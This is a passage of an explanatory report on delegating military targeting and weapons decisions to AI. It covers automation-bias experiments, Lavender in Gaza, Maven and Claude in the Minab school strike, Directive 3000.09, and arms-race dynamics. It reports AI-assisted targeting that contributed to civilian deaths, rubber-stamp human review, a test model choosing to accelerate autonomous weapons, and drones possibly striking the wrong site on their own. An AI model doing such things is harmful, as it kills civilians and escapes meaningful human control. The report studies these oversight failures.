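An officer also needs some nerve to keep overruling a system that is usually right, even when she should. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are correct, and her quick look gives her the right answer 80 percent of the time. She will object to eight of the ten wrong recommendations, but also to 18 of the 90 correct ones. More than two thirds of her objections will be mistaken, and her colleagues will notice. She should still refuse all 26 if hitting a wrong target is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a right one, and most officers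 would presumably accept that it is when the wrong target is a family.

Better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch because it gives people fewer reasons to stay alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied.

### Experiments with wrong advice

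*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to look and answer. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

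Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong.

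*What is Human in Judgment?* distinguishes between following good advice and following bad advice. It compares 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. In only those rounds where the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, cadets followed its recommendation 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

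The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520 rounds in total. The paper's analysis includes about as many, 516.

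Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as tested was no more accurate, yet they see the cadets' greater confidence in it as well placed. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the testing was good, but an officer in the field can seldom check that.

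The design may also make people look more independent than they would be at work. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone using Maven may see the software's box around a truck before forming any opinion. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software raised no alarm. The participants were cadets earning a little course credit, so the study can't show how experienced officers behave after ten hours on shift in a war.

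### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 findings among other sources, blame both machine and human failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles both failed, and the units routinely relied on the automated settings.

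That practice matters because a crew that follows it may be doing what the army trained it to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly argues that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Teaching each operator to be more skeptical would help little. A battery crew that thinks a missile is coming also risks its own life by waiting, so it has a much better excuse for a quick decision than an officer approving a strike on a building.

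### Lavender

The best-known claim that approval has become a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, described a system called Lavender. According to *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, +972's interview with reporter Yuval Abraham, Lavender scored more than two million residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army chose a threshold and treated anyone above it as a militant. UPI (2024) reports that the list reached 37,000 people.

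According to Human Rights Watch (2024), such a tool probably takes data from engineers on people the army already suspects and searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. In a book, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests clues such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though many civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

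The army also used systems called the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Abraham says the army allowed a strike on one suspected junior militant even if it expected the strike to kill up to 20 civilians.

According to the original investigation, excerpted in Longreads (2024), officers could adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without examining the raw intelligence. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

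If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. It isn't publicly known how many of them Israeli forces attacked. Checking that a target is male would catch only the errors in which the software had marked a woman. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days, which is slow but possible for an army at war for many months.

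The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm from each strike.

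The army's denial of any predictive system is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The group thinks this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. But the army's statement about its directives and +972's account could both be true, because an order may require an independent examination and an officer may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Nobody can measure this gap between formal and effective delegation by reading the order.

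Other details remain uncertain. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but couldn't document when or where the army used any of these systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second review time is especially doubtful because it describes one person's habit. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing the Washington Post, says that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

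If so, people made the most important decision when they set the threshold. A commander who lowers it adds thousands of names at once, all with weaker evidence than the names already there. This fits Lindsay's suspicion that lax Israeli rules did more harm than automation bias. But a permissive threshold makes each later review more important, and a reviewer who doesn't look at the evidence can't remove the names wrongly added.

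### The school in Minab

The fullest account of the American strike on the primary school in Minab, Iran, comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Bloomberg interviewed them for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which the Los Angeles Times published in 2026. The article reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts exceed 170 dead.

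The school stood on land that had been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 it had its own entrances, and walls separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the school as a military facility when the war began.

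Before February 28, staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier wars, but according to the officials, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

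Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials said they were relying too much on AI, though it isn't clear why staff expected this. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The Los Angeles Times adds that a review might not have caught the error.

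In the Los Angeles Times article, Palantir says that it has no duty to vouch for the data or to spot flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. If the officials are also right, Palantir thought checking was the government's job, while some government staff thought the software was doing it. This would be an error of omission, which the experiment with the cadets could not test.

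The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the strike on the school is still unknown. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. This describes Claude's general use and doesn't show that it ranked this school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, because the company cannot see exactly how the military uses its models. He believed that a human had made the final decision, as his company's principle requires. A human probably did, but the principle doesn't specify what that person should have checked before deciding.

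According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Pentagon still had not released its findings by November 26, although officials had said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Neither the officials' account nor the UN findings reveal how long anyone looked at the Minab file, what the screen showed, or whether anyone objected.

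### Would people do better alone?

Some former military officials say "Humans — not AI — are to blame" for Minab, according to a Semafor report repeated by Military Times. People had failed to update the database, and the mistake went uncorrected for years before Maven recommended the site. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, who would have lived if the crew had deferred to the ship's Aegis system. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

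So a person with more time and less software might not have spared the school. AI may still have contributed, because someone might have opened a recent image in the hours that Maven saved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies current military tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error".

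AI could also help challenge the assumptions. In the Bloomberg article that NDTV republished, experts suggested automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The Minab school had its own website. A program could check a thousand buildings this way overnight, while few commanders would assign enough analysts to do the same. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, according to the Los Angeles Times article.

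This seems the most promising use of AI in targeting, but it could recreate the problem. Once officers know that the software looks for schools, they may treat the absence of a warning as proof that there is no school. The Pentagon would have to find out how many schools the feature misses.

A fair test would give officers old cases with known answers. Some teams would use the software and others wouldn't, all under the same deadlines. Researchers would count the wrong targets each team approved and the right ones it refused. A third group could use the software without a deadline, to show whether time pressure or the software causes the errors. Wartime records would also help if they showed how long each review lasted, how often reviewers refused, and what investigators later found at the site. A refusal rate means little by itself, because reviewers who refuse 1 percent of targets may have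 excellent software or may be approving targets without checking them.

### Making the check count

One remedy is to have the reviewer record what she thinks an image shows before she sees the software's label. If the two differ, a second person has to look at the image. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. That is a reason to worry about using a language model to draft the legal case for each strike, because the reviewer then starts with an argument for approving it.

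Planted test cases would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security services use a similar test, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A command could mix known errors into the queue, such as a hospital labeled as a barracks, and count how many its officers reject. If 100 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and reviewers never refuse a correct one, catching 10 percent of the errors leaves 90 wrong targets among the 990 they approve. Catching 80 percent leaves 20 among 920. The command can estimate the catch rate from the planted cases, which also give officers a reason to expect mistakes. A planted target could reach a crew that fires on it, so the system must remove every one before an order can go out.

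A rate limit caps how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. This would be a bad rule for a truck that will reach a tunnel in twelve minutes, but buildings don't move. The school in Minab had stood for years, and only the war's timetable made it urgent. At four buildings an hour, 21 officers could review 1,000 in twelve hours, so the limit would require few staff. But it would achieve little by itself, because an officer can spend her fifteen minutes rereading the same outdated record. She also needs a recent image, the date of the last check, and any notes that analysts have left in other systems.

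Commanders can impose a rate limit with an order, but most of the other remedies require software changes, and suppliers build what their customers request. "Militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools," Lewis told O'Connor, "so they don’t get them."

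## Which laws, rules and habits hold delegation back?

No American law limits how many targets an officer may approve in an hour or requires the military to test her by planting errors among the proposed targets. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, and software that only proposes targets mostly falls outside it. The law of war applies to every attack, but its treaties predate this software. Much of the delay in delegation comes from more ordinary obstacles, such as security paperwork and officials who risk more by approving a system than by refusing it.

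### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't ban them. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

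Judgment also doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch a drone may have exercised enough judgment, even if the drone then chooses which truck to hit. The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further human intervention and sets out how to get one approved. It doesn't require a person in the loop. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, forces using autonomous functions had always kept one there, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

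Its more specific requirements include testing the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more input. By that standard, an American drone couldn't use the Russian program that strikes anywhere after jamming. A drone that kept searching until its fuel ran out might comply if its commander had deliberately chosen the area and accepted the flight time.

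Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the developers can correct unintended behavior quickly and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the services later make a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets, they need both approvals again. Early prototypes and experiments come before the first approval, so a project can be well advanced before senior officials review it.

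Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised defenses that shoot at objects attacking a base or a crewed ship. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on deployment are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use nonlethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. For anything else, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver removes only the senior review and its checklist. The directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but the service that wants the weapon would largely judge for itself whether it had met them.

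It is unclear how often this review has happened, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon later refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. An article in War on the Rocks calls the criteria common sense and says any weapon should be able to meet them. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision might encourage program managers, because they now know what requirements they have to meet. If both are right, the review would delay a sound weapon and stop only a bad one. That is a reasonable aim, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether the review works that way.

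### Why targeting software mostly escapes

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which leaves out Maven. When an officer picks a truck from Maven's list of possible targets and an aircraft attacks it with a guided bomb, the directive covers the bomb but not the list.

Oddly, the directive's requirements for targeting software depend on where it is installed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the ones already selected. If a company builds that software into a missile launcher, it has to pass realistic testing and have an understandable display, but this directive requires neither if the company installs it on a headquarters computer.

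Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must check that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs" that could cause a failure. A similar rule for Maven might have made a difference in Minab, because it would have given somebody a formal duty to look for outdated records. Palantir and some of the government's staff apparently left that job to each other.

Other Pentagon policies cover this kind of software but are weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of how the tenets were used for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

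Her team surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. More worryingly, the division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO expects the others to stay empty.

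Members of the House of Representatives want to close the gap with a version of the annual defense bill that would have the Pentagon write rules for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change" in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that many specialists check one another in ordinary planning, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

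A lot would depend on the word "intended". Maven is plainly meant for targeting, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't, so the rule might not apply when a general asks one to help him think through a decision, as Major General Taylor did in South Korea.

### The missing directive and the unfinished bill

Congress has mostly asked for information so far. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The law gives the committees no veto, and the weapon may already be in use when they are notified, but the Pentagon must still put its reasons in writing for the people who approve its budget.

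President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, with commanders accountable for its use. It also sets terms for suppliers, which are part of a separate dispute.

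Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to warn against shortening tests or weakening human judgment, his office said. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. His argument is fair for a missile that might hit its own crew, but less reassuring for errors that harm foreign civilians.

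The 90 days ended on September 3. No new directive seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If so, the law requires it to tell the defense committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, completed in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarizes them. The draft would turn the existing review process into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository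 of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The supervision rule, read literally, is stricter than the directive. A drone like the V2U without a modem could not meet it, since nobody can supervise or stop a weapon they can't contact. The repository could be just as useful if it included targeting software. An officer who rejects a school recommended as a target has prevented an accident, and counting such refusals would provide some of the best evidence of whether human review works.

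The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not oppose these weapons. NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't spell out what appropriate human judgment would look like. A separate section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. This matters because an officer who has never built a target file by hand will struggle to check one.

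None of this was law in early December. The House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 on July 22. The Senate had failed to start debate on its bill eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congressional leaders then negotiated a combined package. On December 4, Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, an article about chip exports, that they could release the package within days and that Congress had passed such a bill every year for half a century. There was no public word on whether the autonomy rules had survived.

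If the negotiators drop the rules, Congress could revive them next year. Most of the language came from two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and their party takes control of both chambers in January. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### What the law of war demands

Three duties matter most here. Distinction means that attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The fullest statement of these duties is in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the addition, but it accepts all three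 duties in its military manuals.

None of these rules requires a person to fire the weapon. They apply to whoever plans and orders the attack, so if a drone chooses which truck to attack, the legal question is what its commander could reasonably expect when she launched it. If the drone flies for ten minutes along a road through empty desert, she might judge the risk to civilians well. If it searches for two hours near a town, a market could open and make her judgment out of date before the drone finds a target.

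The legal duty to take feasible precautions may become more demanding as software improves. Checking a thousand buildings against public maps was once hard to do in a night, so a commander could say that it was not feasible. That excuse is weaker now that a program can do it easily. Armies that adopt AI to find targets faster may therefore be legally expected to use it for checking as well.

Lawyers must also review a new weapon before an army fields it. If a weapon goes through senior approval, the directive requires a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. The lawyers mainly consider whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, and nearly any weapon that can be aimed and controlled has some lawful use. Passing the review doesn't guarantee that each later attack will be lawful.

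New treaty limits are unlikely soon. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But the United Nations talks, which began in 2014, work by consensus, and the United States doesn't support a ban. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military AI that is not legally binding, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024.

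Fear of prosecution probably limits delegation less than fear of a public inquiry does. Commanders are personally responsible for obeying the law of war, but a war crimes conviction usually requires proof that the accused meant to do wrong or was at least reckless. An officer who honestly relied on an approved program would be hard to convict, and the program itself can't be prosecuted. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021.

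A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for every attack that uses an AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. This would raise *B*, the blame for a machine's mistake in the delegation rule given earlier, for that commander. She should then check the machine's work more carefully if she has the time and the data. If she has neither, the law would create the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

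### Nuclear weapons

Governments come closest to ruling out delegation when it comes to nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and the United States and China cannot inspect each other's software.

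The American promise may also have become weaker. Guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security turned the promise into a prohibition. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and the public part of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The prohibition could survive in the classified annex that Trump ordered, or in other nuclear rules. Nothing suggests that anyone in the administration wants a machine to launch a missile, but it is unclear which written rule now prohibits that.

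The Senate committee's draft would ban autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The idea has had support from both parties since at least 2023. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a separate proposal with a similar ban.

The committee's ban covers less than the 2022 promise because it leaves out the work of informing the president. It would still let AI choose nuclear targets, which a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. It would apparently also let a program estimate whether an attack is under way and draft the president's list of responses. A president with ten minutes to decide may have little besides that estimate to go on. This is another case of effective delegation, which a ban on machine launches does not prevent.

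### Paperwork, data and careers

Everyday barriers affect far more software than the directive does. The best known is the authority to operate, a security approval that has taken some vendors more than six months to get. NSPM-11 ordered agencies to change their buying procedures so that they get advanced models from several companies faster. The Senate committee's bill would make the security process more uniform across the services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The House version would speed up authorization for AI models.

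Secrecy requirements are harder to streamline. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in effect since September 2026, that bar developers from putting nonpublic code or documents into an AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the Pentagon's own systems. For proprietary software, the supplier must also guarantee that it won't share government data or use it to train outside models. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent developers from using a better commercial tool as soon as they find one.

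A model also has to run on secure computers. NSPM-11 ordered a plan for high-security computing centers and a range for testing AI, both of which depend on money from Congress. It also directed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to start exchanging data and models across separate networks, which suggests they could not already do so easily.

Incompatible systems slow adoption, and they can also block warnings. In the Minab case, they kept an analyst's warning out of Maven but didn't stop anyone from adding the school to it.

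Career structures can also hold delegation back, because an officer who specializes in robots may fall behind colleagues who command ships or fly jets if her service has no established career path for robotics. The November memo from Project Agincourt, which Vincent obtained, is meant to fix this by having the services create career fields and enlisted specialties for robotics. New specialties will also give some officers a personal interest in using more robots, as pilots have in buying aircraft.

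The evidence on trust is mixed. The troops in Somalia who disconnected an early version of Maven had good reason to distrust it, because it didn't work. But the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser just because the researchers described it as well tested. If experienced officers react the same way, distrust is a weak barrier to delegation, because a good briefing could remove it even if the software hadn't improved.

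### How Hegseth lowered one barrier

A memo that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 shows how quickly a determined secretary can change the odds that a system is approved for use. It concerns weapons and sensors that protect American bases and forces from drones. Units had struggled to get permission to use them, even as unknown drones flew over military sites.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo covers four kinds of approval: permission to connect to networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim permission while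 others finish the paperwork.

The most important change is that anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's joint counter-drone task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

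He has ordered officials to count *D*, the loss from waiting in the earlier rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety official sees a 5 percent chance that a jammer will cause an accident, for which she would bear 100 units of blame. If she approves it, she can expect 5 units of blame on average. If refusing has no consequences for her, she refuses. If refusing means a signed explanation and a call from the secretary's office, which together are as bad for her as 10 units of blame, she approves anything with less than a 10 percent chance of an accident, including this jammer, even though it is no safer than before.

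This may well be an improvement, because an official who can ignore the harm from delay, such as a drone destroying a parked aircraft, will be too cautious. But the 10 units are the same whether the base faces a swarm or a single toy drone, so the pressure to approve doesn't depend on the actual threat.

The memo doesn't change the rules on using these systems in operations or authorize anyone to break the law, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth also wrote that buying equipment is not a success until people can use it lawfully and safely. And defense against drones is an easy case, because the targets are machines. But signed refusals and 30-day deadlines aren't specific to jammers, so the Pentagon could apply the same method to the senior review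 of autonomous weapons without removing any wording about human judgment.

### Which barriers would survive an order to remove them?

A barrier blocks delegation only if it stands when the people in charge want it gone. Few of these do.

| Barrier | Who could remove it | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | The president, unless Congress enacts the ban | Blocks the launch decision, but not the analysis behind it |
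| Law of war | Nobody lawfully, by order alone | Blocks indiscriminate uses, but not autonomy as such |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The defense secretary, or his deputy by waiver | Slows |
| Security approvals and legal deadlines | Mostly the defense secretary | Slows |
| Secure computing and shared data | Congress and the agencies, with money and time | Slows |
| Officers' distrust | Good results, or persuasive claims of them | Slows, perhaps not for long |

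The table lists almost nothing that blocks the delegation of summaries, plans and target nominations to AI. A command that wants software to propose every target it strikes needs a security approval, data and computers, and the administration is trying to make all three easier to get.

Delay can still be worthwhile if testers use the time. During a six-month wait for network approval, they could measure how often a program mistakes a school for a barracks. But this approval concerns only whether the software is secure enough to run on the network, so a program can pass without anyone having measured those mistakes.

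## Does competition with rivals force governments to delegate more?

Officials who want to lower these barriers often point to a rival. In 2016 Robert Work, who approved Project Maven a year later, asked what the United States would do if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that could decide faster, "even if they're bad," while American machines only helped people. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Even if no government wants machines in charge, each delegates because it fears losing to one that already has, and all of them end up with less control over their forces than they would like.

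### The argument as a game

Suppose we and a rival each choose whether to keep a person in every decision to attack or to delegate those decisions to machines. Using invented numbers, suppose also that if only one side delegates, it gains 5 from being faster and the other loses 5. Any side that delegates also loses 2 from accidents and lost control. Each cell gives our result first and the rival's second.

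| | Rival keeps people | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep people | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| We delegate | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Delegating is better for us whether the rival keeps people in its decisions (3 instead of 0) or delegates too (−2 instead of −5). The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate, and both are worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term a Reuters report in Dawn used in February 2026 for the choice governments face over restricting military AI.

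The result assumes that governments gain more from speed than they lose by delegating, that neither can hold the other to a promise, and that both care mainly about winning battles. A small change to the numbers gives a different game. A government with no plans to attack anyone may lose 5 by being slower but gain only 1 by being faster, which is less than the 2 it loses by delegating. If both governments are like this, each prefers to keep people in its decisions unless the other delegates. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because winning it could be disastrous too.

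In both games, each side is better off if its rival keeps people in charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore suggests that countries might insist on human control of their adversaries' forces. It also says that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators, but that conclusion follows only if the real payoffs resemble those in the table.

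Language models also give different answers when asked whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios, includes a defense minister facing this choice. Although the test describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

### When does speed win?

Speed decides whether a ship survives a missile five seconds away, and navies automated the decision to fire at such missiles decades ago. Most attacks take much longer, and human approval takes up little of that time. Suppose staff need two hours to find a target and prepare a strike, an officer needs five minutes to approve it, and the missile flies for thirty minutes. Removing the officer saves about 3 percent of the time. A rival that automates the preparation and keeps the officer gets nearly all the available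 time savings.

Competition should push armies to automate searching and preparation long before they automate approval, which is roughly what the United States has done with Maven. But the pressure on the officer who approves strikes grows as the other steps get faster. If preparation takes one minute and an armed drone is already a minute away, the five minutes she takes are 71 percent of the total, and someone will propose removing her from the process.

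Planning a campaign is different because troops, ships and ammunition still take weeks to move. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, an article from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now outpaces "unaided human cognition". That is a good reason to give commanders software, but a weaker reason to replace them. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects it will be decades before war moves too fast for people to follow. Parts of war could reach that speed sooner, since the Pentagon's agent network is already meant to give commanders options within seconds.

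Work's phrase "even if they're bad" makes sense in a duel. If two artillery crews are trying to destroy each other, a machine that shoots first and is right 80 percent of the time will usually beat a crew that is right 95 percent of the time. This assumes that a wrong shot is merely wasted. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that the Latvian military has discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If that theory is right, a quick decision gained Ukraine nothing and harmed an ally.

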